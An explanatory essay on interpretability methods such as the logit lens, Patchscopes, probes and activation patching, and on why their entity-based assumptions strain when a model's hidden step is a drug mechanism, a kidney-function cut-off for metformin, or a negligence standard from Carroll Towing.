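# Reading a language model's hidden reasoning steps when they are mechanisms, thresholds or legal standards

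## How do current methods look for an unstated step?

A large language model, a neural network that continues text, often answers a question correctly without writing out the steps a person would need to work through. An intermediate step is anything a solver works out between question and answer, whether or not it is written down. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has produced several methods for finding such steps in the numbers a model computes. Researchers usually test these methods on questions whose hidden step is a named thing, such as a person, country or company. In medicine and law, the hidden step is often something else, such as the mechanism by which one drug alters the effect of another, the comparison of a laboratory value with a cut-off, or the judgement of whether a driver took reasonable care.

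Whether the methods carry over to such cases depends on what they assume, which is easiest to see from how they work. This section distinguishes three claims: that somebody can name a concept from the model's internal state, that the state encodes the concept, and that the model uses it to reach the answer. A state can encode something that the model doesn't use to reach the answer. A readout, which is any procedure that turns the internal numbers into words, a score or a label, can also miss something the state encodes or report something it doesn't.

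### Tokens, layers and the two-hop question

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, processes each position separately. Information never flows from a later token to an earlier one. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

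A layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

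The standard test question requires two facts in sequence. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Lennon, the object of the first triple and the subject of the second, is called the bridge entity. His name is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if it appears in the activations, the model has presumably retrieved it.

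Researchers look inside the model because a right answer alone is weak evidence that it took the unstated step. A model asked for the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* could answer "Yoko Ono" without first identifying John Lennon. Plenty of text mentions her close to the song's title, and the model could have learned that association directly. It could also have learned "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models break such a query into single hops or encode the composed relation as a whole.

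### Three ways to read the bridge entity

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, is the simplest of the three readouts. It applies the model's final output step to an activation from the middle of the stack. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give a derivation that makes plain what the method leaves out. Because layers only add, the model's final scores are a function of any earlier activation plus everything that the remaining layers contribute:

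$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \geq \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U.$$

Set the sum to zero and the logit lens remains:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U.$$

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, roughly what the model would output if it stopped at layer $\ell$. The ranking is meaningful only to the extent that the middle layers represent information the same way the last layer does. Belrose and colleagues found that they often don't. Their tuned lens first applies a learned correction, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, to the activation, which they fit so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction.

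Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used the logit lens to test for bridge entities. In their example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They applied the lens to the activation at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". For comparison, they replaced "Superstition" with a song by someone else, such as "Thriller", and counted how often the original prompt gave Stevie Wonder the higher score. Chance is 50%. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, the share rose with depth and peaked at 71% in layer 31. That is the model's last layer (counting from zero), where the lens simply gives the model's ordinary next-token prediction, so the peak may partly reflect how often a name follows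 such a description in normal prose. A second comparison changed the relation instead of the song ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") and peaked at 63% in layer 20, which is a weaker result but comes from well inside the model. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses this approach. It follows the bridge entity's probability from layer to layer at the position of the first relation, and takes the output of layer 5 there as the model's representation of the entity.

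*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that produces text rather than the ranking of tokens that the logit lens produces. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt, such as the one about *Imagine*, and saves the activation they want to interpret. They then run the model on a second, unrelated prompt written to draw out a description. For entities, this prompt lists names with a short gloss after each (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends in a bare "x". While the model processes this prompt, the researcher replaces the activation at "x" with the saved one and lets the run continue. If the saved vector encodes John Lennon in a form that the later layers can use, the model should continue the pattern with his name and a few words about him.

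The method can show how a model identifies an entity over successive layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fed the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" to Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and decoded the last token at each layer. The first layers gave a country in the United Kingdom, layer 5 gave the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 gave Diana herself with her dates. The logit lens is a special case of this method that inserts the saved vector directly into the last layer. With an earlier insertion point, the model's own layers help decode the vector. This is the method's strength but also its main weakness, because, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the computation after the insertion can add information. The output may therefore contain more than the vector did.

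A probe is a separate classifier. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the model turns an input $x$ into an activation $f_\ell(x)$, and the probe $g$ maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a label $z$. The researcher collects many inputs with known labels, freezes the model, trains $g$ on some of the activations and measures its accuracy on the rest. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations. The models answered questions of up to four hops (who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of Jennifer?). At each hop the right entity was one of 100 candidates, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time. The researchers trained a linear probe for each hop at every layer and token position. The activations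 consistently encoded all four entities only at the last token of the prompt.

High accuracy can come from the probe itself, which may have memorised its training examples. Belinkov describes a control that trains the probe on random labels to see how well it learns them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, and linear probes tend to be more selective than complicated ones.

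Patchscopes needs no training and no list of labels. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared it with linear probes on twelve tasks, such as identifying a company's chief executive from the activation of the company's name, and reported that it did significantly better on six. On the chief-executive task, Patchscopes averaged 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. However, the scoring favored Patchscopes, which was marked correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of output for any choice of insertion layer, whereas the probe was scored on a single prediction. Several tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which put the probes at a disadvantage because they must be trained on those examples.

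### Testing whether the model uses what a readout finds

None of these readouts shows that the model relies on the bridge entity. Belinkov makes this point about probes, which researchers train after the model is finished. A probe's success shows a correlation between activation and label that the model may never use. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

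Activation patching is the common way to do that. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats this for every other layer and position. Patchscopes works similarly, but in activation patching the second prompt is an ordinary question and the researcher measures how its answer changes.

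Suppose a researcher replaces the activation at the last token of *Imagine* with its counterpart from "The spouse of the performer of Space Oddity is", and the answer changes from Yoko Ono to David Bowie's wife, Iman. The activation at that position clearly matters, but the patch replaced everything it held about the song, not just the performer. The answer would also change if the model went straight from song to spouse. A patch from another Lennon song would be a useful control, since it should leave the answer unchanged if the performer is what matters. Yao and colleagues could run a stricter test because they had made up the facts. They chose pairs of questions that differed only in the entity at one hop, and measured how far the patch lowered the probability of the correct answer. Swapping the first-hop entity had its largest effect in the first layer, the second-hop entity mattered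 mainly in the second and third layers, and the later hops followed in order. This is among the strongest evidence in this literature that a model uses its intermediate steps, though it comes from a very small model and a tidy set of invented facts.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying an activation from an altered prompt into the original one ("noising") tests whether it is necessary for the answer, and copying from the original into the altered one ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If the answer needs both components A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, although A is essential. If either one is enough, removing A leaves the answer unchanged even when the model was using A. Real models have backup components that compensate in this way when a researcher disables the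 main one. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### The bridge entity in pretrained models

Biran and colleagues combined these tools to study models trained on ordinary text. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tried to remove those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model still produced Yoko Ono when the query was shortened to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then drew two groups from the remaining queries for each model, one where it answered both the first hop and the full query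 correctly, and one where it answered each hop correctly by itself but failed on the combination. Each group had only 172 to 656 queries.

When applied to the last token of the first hop (the end of "Imagine") in six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases.

| Model | Layers | Decoded, full query answered correctly | Decoded, full query answered wrongly |
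|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 48% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 46% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 61% |

The first success came early, on average around layer 9 of 32 in LLaMA 2 7B and layer 5 in the Pythia models. The final answer (Yoko Ono in the example) emerged later, at the last token of the prompt, in 71% to 86% of the queries that the model got right. Biran and colleagues conclude that the lower layers resolve the first hop and the upper layers then use the result for the second. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites the finding as part of a larger body of evidence that different layers have different functions.

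The percentages rest on a generous count. Biran and colleagues inserted each activation at every possible layer, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a single hit as success. For a 32-layer model, that makes 96 attempts per activation. The caveat about added information also matters here, since the layers after the insertion have themselves stored who performed *Imagine* and might supply Lennon from a vector that held only the song. But decoding is imperfect, and Biran and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. The method can overcount for some queries and undercount for others.

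The small difference between the two right-hand columns is perhaps more telling. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity was equally easy to decode whether the model answered correctly or not, and in Pythia 6.9B it was slightly easier to decode when the model failed. So a readable bridge entity does not mean that the model used it. Biran and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the first hop resolving too late, at a depth where the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model a second pass through the layers in between. For 32% to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the position, copying between some pair of layers produced the right answer. They picked the pairs after seeing which ones worked, so the result suggests that the information was recoverable but does not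 provide a working repair.

### What the methods assume

These methods work as well as they do partly because a step like "John Lennon" is easy to look for. They rely, to varying degrees, on five features of such steps.

1. The step has a name. The entity prompt in Patchscopes is a list of names with descriptions, and a researcher who scores its output has to know which name would count as a hit.

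2. The name begins with a distinctive token. Yang and colleagues score only the first one. "Stevie" narrows the field a good deal; "John" hardly does. Patchscopes can write out the full name and a probe needs only a label, so this weighs mostly on the logit lens.

3. The step takes one value from a list. Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function with a single output, and where a subject has several possible objects they keep the best-known. The probes of Yao and colleagues choose among exactly 100 people.

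4. Every sound solver would pass through the same value. Nobody can get from *Imagine* to Yoko Ono by way of these two facts without going through Lennon. This is what allows a researcher to count his presence as evidence of reasoning and his absence as a sign of a shortcut. Pan and colleagues describe work that uses Patchscopes in this way, to tell real two-hop reasoning from direct association.

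5. The step appears at a findable position before the answer. Biran and colleagues looked at the end of the first hop because the model has by then taken in everything needed to identify Lennon, and they often found him there. Yao and colleagues probed the corresponding position in their small models, got low accuracy, and found the bridge entities only at the last token of the prompt.

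## Which steps in medicine and law are not entities?

Many questions in medicine and law depend on a step that lacks most of these features. The missing features differ between a drug interaction, a cut-off on a kidney test and a finding that a barge owner was careless.

### A mechanism: clarithromycin and simvastatin

One example is the question "A patient on simvastatin starts a course of clarithromycin. What is the main danger?" The answer is muscle damage. An enzyme called CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin, a statin that lowers cholesterol. Clarithromycin, an antibiotic, inhibits that enzyme, so the body clears simvastatin more slowly, the drug builds up in the blood, and the risk to the muscles rises.

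Most of this chain is in the official US label for a brand of simvastatin, the FDA's *ZOCOR (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use* (the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, is the US drug regulator). It lists clarithromycin among the strong CYP3A4 inhibitors that patients must not take with simvastatin, because these drugs increase exposure to it and so the risk of muscle damage. Exposure means the area under the curve of the drug's concentration in the blood over time. Malone, Horn and colleagues, in *Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin*, supply the link in between, which is reduced clearance. In textbook pharmacology,

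$$\text{exposure} = \frac{F \times \text{dose}}{CL},$$

where $F$ is the fraction of the dose that reaches the general circulation and $CL$ is the clearance, the volume of blood that the body rids of the drug per unit of time.

Strictly, "cleared more slowly" describes only the denominator. CYP3A4 inhibitors also reduce the breakdown of a swallowed statin before it reaches the general circulation, according to *Risks of Adverse Events Following Coprescription of Statins and Calcium Channel Blockers*. This raises $F$. Normally less than 5% of a simvastatin dose reaches the general circulation, so $F$ can rise a lot. Clarithromycin increases simvastatin exposure about tenfold, according to *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction*.

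Finding the enzyme CYP3A4 in an activation wouldn't establish that the model had worked out the interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin. The enzyme looks like a bridge entity because it has a name and links a fact about one drug to a fact about the other. But it also links simvastatin to midazolam, a sedative, because it breaks down both. Simvastatin doesn't inhibit the enzyme, and the FDA cites a study of 12 healthy volunteers in which an 80 mg dose had no effect on the metabolism of midazolam. A readout could return "CYP3A4" for both pairs of drugs, but the dangerous interaction occurs only in the pair with clarithromycin, which inhibits the enzyme.

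The two pairs differ in the first drug's effect on the enzyme, a relation that has a sign. Clarithromycin lowers the enzyme's activity ($-1$), and the enzyme's activity lowers the level of simvastatin ($-1$). The product is $+1$, so the level of simvastatin rises. Simvastatin has no effect on the enzyme's activity ($0$), so it doesn't change the level of midazolam.

The size of the effect matters too, because somebody who knew only that a drug inhibits CYP3A4 couldn't tell whether to rule out simvastatin or limit its dose. Posaconazole, an antifungal, raises simvastatin exposure about tenfold, and the FDA rules out the combination. Verapamil and amlodipine, two blood-pressure drugs that also inhibit CYP3A4, raise exposure about 2.5-fold and 1.8-fold. Patients on these can still take simvastatin, but only up to 10 mg a day with verapamil and 20 mg with amlodipine.

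This step has both a direction and a size, so it doesn't fit the assumption that a step takes one value from a list. It also has no fixed name. One pharmacist would write "reduced clearance", another "slower metabolism" or "higher statin levels", and all of these begin with ordinary words that aren't specific to pharmacology. Even the enzyme is hard to identify with a method that scores only the first token, because a tokenizer may well split "CYP3A4" into pieces, and the first piece could also begin the name of a related enzyme such as CYP2D6.

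A solver can also reason soundly without considering the enzyme. Malone and colleagues point out that clarithromycin also inhibits a protein that carries statins into the liver, and a pharmacologist could explain part of the rise in statin levels that way. A model that had memorised the FDA's list of forbidden combinations would need no mechanism at all. Cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, is on that list although nobody fully understands how it raises statin levels, so a correct warning about it can't depend on knowing the full mechanism.

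The only assumption that mostly holds is that the step has a findable position. A model can't work out the interaction until it has read both drug names, so a researcher can start looking at the second name. They might find a direction there, meaning a line in the space of activations along which the vector moves further the more simvastatin the model predicts in the blood. Such a direction could represent both the sign and the size of the effect. Alternatively, the model might have learned a relation, an operation that maps the first drug to its effect on the second.

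### A threshold: metformin and kidney function

Metformin lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. When the kidneys work poorly, the drug can increase the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of how much fluid the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. The units are mL/minute/1.73 m², and lower values mean worse function. In its revised warnings on metformin, the FDA (2016) set several cut-offs on this scale:

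| Situation | Instruction |
|---|---|
| eGFR below 30 | Do not use metformin |
| eGFR between 30 and 45, not yet taking metformin | Starting is not recommended |
| eGFR falls below 45 in a patient already taking metformin | Assess the benefits and risks of continuing |
| eGFR between 30 and 60, imaging with an iodine-based dye planned | Stop at or before the procedure and re-test 48 hours after it |

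Suppose the question is whether a patient with an eGFR of 28 can take metformin. The answer is no, and the unstated step is the comparison $28 < 30$.

The cut-off does have a name, "30", which makes it look like a target for the logit lens. But the token is common in all kinds of text, and a high score for it wouldn't show that the model had compared anything with it. The number also needn't be in any activation. Suppose a unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers computes

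$$\max(0,\; 30 - x),$$

where $x$ is the patient's eGFR. The unit outputs 2 when the eGFR is 28 and 0 when it is 32. The 30 belongs to the unit's weights, which are the same for every input, so the activation holds only the result of the comparison. A readout that searched activations for "30" could miss a model that was applying the cut-off correctly. A model might also avoid arithmetic altogether. Doctors usually write eGFR as a whole number, and a model could have learned separately for each common value whether "stop metformin" tends to follow.

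The comparison has two possible results, so this example fits a list better than the drug interaction does. A researcher can label each case "below" or "not below" and train a probe on the labels. The comparison's position is also fairly predictable, since it can't happen before the model has read the 28 and identified the drug in question.

The assumption that there is only one route to the answer is harder to defend. The FDA tells patients with severe kidney problems not to take metformin and gives them no number. A solver could recognise an eGFR of 28 as severe impairment and follow that advice without ever comparing it with 30. Older medical texts also use a different cut-off. Until the label changed in 2016, it relied on blood levels of creatinine, a waste product, with limits that Patient Care Online gives as 1.5 mg/dL for men and 1.4 for women. Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail,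 whereas eGFR falls, so the old test checked whether a value was too high rather than too low. Both versions are probably in a large model's training data.

The FDA changed the measure because eGFR reflects factors besides creatinine, such as the patient's age and sex. A question that gave only the patient's age, sex and creatinine level would add a hidden step, calculating eGFR, before the hidden comparison.

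A correct answer for a patient with an eGFR of 28 is little evidence of which cut-off the model applied, because 28 is also below 45. An eGFR of 38 is more informative. At that level, a patient who has never taken metformin generally shouldn't start it, but one who already takes it may be able to continue. A model that had learned "no metformin below 45" would answer correctly at 28 but could be wrong about the patient at 38 who already takes the drug.

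### Rules, standards and open texture

The metformin cut-off resembles what lawyers call a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because the lawmaker sets the limit before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides what speed was reasonable only after somebody has driven. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more later, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them.

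Kaplow treats the number of details in a law as a separate matter, whereas *Rules Versus Standards in Antitrust Adjudication* builds it into the definitions, so that rules have few factors and standards have many. Kaplow's version fits medicine better. The guidance on metformin is quite complicated, but it is still mostly a rule because the FDA fixed its cut-offs before any particular patient arrived. It becomes a standard when the eGFR of a patient already on metformin falls to 40, because the doctor then has to weigh the benefits against the risks instead of following a cut-off.

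Timing matters for interpretability because a model can memorise a rule's content during training, and a researcher who knows that content can look for signs of it. With a standard, the model has to derive much of the content from the facts of the case, so a readout has no stored value to recover. But courts publish their decisions and later courts follow them, so a model may have learned how judges usually apply a standard to a familiar type of accident.

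A rule can also be vague. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general words have clear cases and also borderline cases that their meaning doesn't settle. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Chinese criminal law, which usually punishes theft in a dwelling more severely than common theft. It can be unclear whether a school dormitory, a tent or a motorhome is a dwelling. A judge's decision that the word "dwelling" covers a particular tent is an intermediate step. The word alone doesn't identify that step, because it was already in the statute.

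### A standard: reasonable care

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care to avoid causing harm. The best-known attempt to define reasonable care is in *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C* in New York Harbor. The barge broke loose with five others and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the barge's attendant, had left 21 hours before the accident, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame.

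Judge Learned Hand first went through earlier decisions and found no general rule. In one case the court had found fault with a bargee who went ashore for breakfast, because he must have known that dock workers were apt to cast off the lines. In another it refused to blame a barge whose attendant had been away from 9 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. on his own business. Hand's explanation was that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability $P$ that the barge will break away, the gravity $L$ of the injury if it does, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if it failed to take a precaution for which

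$$B < P \times L.$$

For example, suppose an attendant costs $10 a day and a barge that breaks loose does $25,000 of damage. On a day when the chance of breaking loose is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $25, so leaving the barge unattended is careless. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is only $5, and the owner needn't pay for an attendant.

These numbers are invented, and Hand used none. He introduced the algebra with "possibly" and then argued from circumstances. A storm or a crowded harbor makes an accident more likely, but a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and he has to go ashore sometimes. The court decided only that, with barges constantly moving around the harbor during the short January days of wartime, the owner should have had a bargee aboard in daylight working hours unless he had an excuse for being away. It left open whether the bargee had to be aboard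 at night, which local custom might settle. The owner recovered all of its loss from the collision but only two thirds of its loss from the sinking.

The formula is therefore one way to describe the reasoning, but it isn't clear that the court used it to reach its answer. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American negligence law that the American Law Institute adopted in 2010 (Steenson, 2023), includes much the same factors. Section 3 lists three primary factors for judging whether conduct lacks reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. But it lists them as things to consider and doesn't put them into an inequality.

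Courts also disagree about which questions come before this one. Steenson explains that under the Restatement, foreseeability plays no part in deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care. The Iowa Supreme Court took this approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). According to Sloven's *Who Could Have Seen This Coming?* (2015), the court also endorsed a general duty of reasonable care. In Arizona, the plaintiff has to prove in every negligence case that a duty existed. Two lawyers could therefore both reason soundly about the same accident, even though the one in Arizona has to establish a duty and the one in Iowa can usually skip that step.

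Inside a model, the judgement could be a weighted sum of facts,

$$s = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n + b,$$

where each $f_i$ is 1 if a fact is present and 0 if it isn't, and the model leans towards "careless" when $s$ is above zero. A storm warning would get a positive weight and a good excuse a negative one. This isn't the same as Hand's test, because he multiplies. If there is no chance that the barge will break loose, the size of the possible damage makes no difference to $P \times L$, whereas in a plain sum a large enough loss could tip the result by itself. The two forms meet if the model works with logarithms. For positive quantities, $B < P \times L$ is equivalent to

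$$\log P + \log L - \log B > 0,$$

which is again a weighted sum. A researcher who finds that several facts each push the verdict in the expected direction can't yet tell whether the model has learned Hand's balance, the Restatement's looser list, or just how such cases tend to end.

Of the three examples, the judgement about reasonable care is the least like John Lennon. The phrase "reasonable care" names the question, and the judgement can go either way. It depends on matters of degree, which competent judges can weigh differently. The position in the text where the model can make this judgement is also uncertain. A model has enough information to identify Lennon once it has read "Imagine", but the facts about the barge may be spread over several pages, and the last sentence may reveal that the bargee had been taken to hospital. Any judgement in the activations before that sentence is therefore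 provisional.

### Naming a standard and applying it

A readout that returns "negligence" from a story about the barge *Anna C* shows that the model has recognised the topic, but not that it has weighed the owner's conduct. Lawyers also use the word when they conclude that somebody was not negligent, so "negligence" should be about as easy to find in a story about a careful owner.

Luo and colleagues had to distinguish mentioning a term from applying it when they collected Chinese court judgments to help explain vague legal terms. They first searched for judgments that mentioned a term in the court's reasoning, then had a language model select the cases in which the court gave detailed reasons why the term did or didn't apply. They also built a test of application covering 16 terms, with an average of 166 cases each. The model under test receives the statute, the term and the facts of the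 case, but not the court's reasoning, and has to decide whether the term applies and explain why.

The word "dwelling" is thus in the prompt whether the right answer is yes or no, so decoding it from an activation would reveal nothing about the decision. A correct answer doesn't show that the model considered the facts either. In the cases that Luo and colleagues first selected, the term applied more than ten times as often as it didn't, so a model that always answered "it applies" would have been right over 90% of the time. They think this imbalance may exist because prosecutors bring only well-supported cases to court. The test set has about two positive cases for every negative one, which lowers that score to roughly 67%, still high for a model that ignores the facts.

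Changing the facts of a case reveals more about whether an activation holds the model's judgement. In *Carroll Towing*, the Second Circuit treated the bargee's made-up story as evidence that he had no excuse for his absence. If he had a genuine excuse and all the other facts stayed the same, his employer would not be at fault under the court's holding. The word "negligence" would be likely in both versions, but an activation that holds the model's judgement should differ between them. One pair might show only that the model associates excuses with innocence, so a researcher would also have to vary the weather, the harbor traffic and the cost of keeping somebody aboard.

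## How do the logit lens and Patchscopes fail on such steps?

The logit lens and Patchscopes can both miss a step that an activation encodes, or give a false alarm by showing a step that the activation doesn't encode. So a researcher can't tell from the readout alone whether the model took the step.

No published study appears to have tested either readout on a drug mechanism, a clinical cut-off or a legal standard. The evidence comes mostly from two-hop questions about named things, plus a few tasks with numbers, colors and word meanings, so applying it to medicine and law involves some guesswork.

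### Misses

The logit lens can miss a step that has no one-word name, or show only the first fragment of a longer name. The logit lens and Patchscopes both read one activation at a time, so they can also miss a step that the model has spread over several positions. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns more generally that information later layers rely on may never be among the logit lens's top-ranked tokens.

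Even when the hidden step is an entity, the type of entity matters a great deal. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built 7,232 two-hop questions that a model shouldn't be able to answer by association. A typical one asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year some person was born. They kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora, and they removed guessable questions as Biran and colleagues had. They measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing out the bridge.

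| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |

The overall figures are low because the bridge was a year in 6,975 questions and a country in only 166. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it combined the facts 92.8% of the time. The models are from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the gap between countries and years is relevant to the readouts.

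Yang and colleagues also applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, a small open model, and decoded country bridges more often than year bridges. Like Biran and colleagues, they regard such rates as lower bounds. Mistral may have represented year bridges less often, which would fit the poor answers. But Patchscopes may also be worse at decoding years, because its prompt is a list of named things with descriptions, and "1984" is an odd item in such a list. A year is the closest thing in this dataset to a clinical cut-off, so the same ambiguity would probably affect the metformin example.

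The dataset also leaves out two kinds of step that are common in medicine. The researchers excluded comparisons, because guessing is hard to rule out when there are only two possible answers, and facts with more than one correct object. Both choices make sense for their purposes, but the first would exclude comparing an eGFR with 30, and the second would exclude "what does clarithromycin inhibit?", since clarithromycin inhibits both an enzyme and a transport protein.

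A model can also give the right answer while the readout shows no intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 ten worked examples of a task followed by a new input. They used the logit lens to rank the intermediate result at each layer, and included only cases where the model could do both hops separately. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's antonym (bogus, authentic, *auténtico*), the English antonym rose clearly in the ranking before the Spanish word did. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never became visible, even when the year was right. The intermediate sum was visible in only one of two arithmetic tasks with the same structure, doubling $x + 10$ and doubling $x + 100$. Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate step was only weakly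 related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$).

The director may have been missing from the activations, or the logit lens may have failed to detect him. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes and also intervened on the activations, and both checks supported the logit lens. They also found a plausible reason for the missing step, which tended to be invisible in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a good approximation of the answer's ($r^2 = 0.65$). The model probably does go straight from film to year in many of these cases, but showing this took a second readout, an intervention and an account of the alternative route, because a failed readout by itself does not show that the step is absent.

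### False alarms

Some false alarms come from the words around the activation. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) notes that Patchscopes output from early layers mostly reflects the current token, while output from later layers increasingly reflects the next one. Early-layer output can therefore repeat the prompt, and later-layer output can anticipate the answer. The prompt that elicits the description also biases the output. To correct for this, the researchers ran that prompt without an activation and measured how much each word's probability changed from this baseline when one was inserted.

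Anticipation makes it hard to infer the order of steps from a readout. If a model works through a question one hop at a time, the bridge entity should become decodable before the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested this with Patchscopes on questions of two to four hops in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Among the questions where both the first bridge and the final answer were decodable in Llama 3, the answer appeared in an earlier layer than the bridge in 37.2% of the two-hop questions, 46.0% of the three-hop ones and 69.8% of the four-hop ones.

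The paper attributes this to two stages, recall and extraction. Early layers recall many facts associated with the words so far, at several positions at once, and these can include the final answer. Attention in later layers then extracts what the question needs. On this account, an answer that appears early is something like a guess from association. To test whether such guesses affect the output, the researchers replaced single activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama 3, replacements at the last tokens had much less effect than those at the subject, so the stronger model seems to have relied less on early guesses.

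Some of the inversions may be false positives. Patchscopes tends to produce near-random text from early layers, and *Layer-Order Inversion* acknowledges that common countries and cities in that text can match the right entity by chance. The paper's standard Patchscopes prompt also begins with Syria, which Yang and colleagues had replaced with the video game StarCraft because a country in the prompt could contaminate a test for countries. When *Layer-Order Inversion* discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the answer to four-hop questions in Llama 3 still appeared slightly before the first bridge. On average, the answer first appeared at layer 5.76 and the bridge at 5.93. In GPT-J, the unfiltered four-hop averages were in the expected order, with the bridge at layer 5.37 and the answer at 9.47. These results are reasonable evidence against a strict hop-by-hop order in every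 question, but weaker evidence for recall and extraction.

Another kind of false alarm occurs when familiar associations override what the activation encodes. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "Here is a purple broccoli". They inserted the activation at "broccoli" in place of "x" in a second prompt to ask whether the color of x is green or purple. The model often answered "green". The researchers chose two colors for each object based on how often each appeared beside the object's name in a large text corpus, and always put the less common one in the first prompt. They compared objects for which the model strongly preferred the usual color with objects for which it didn't. The preference lowered the share of correct readouts by 11.84% to 28.47%, or 18.84% on average.

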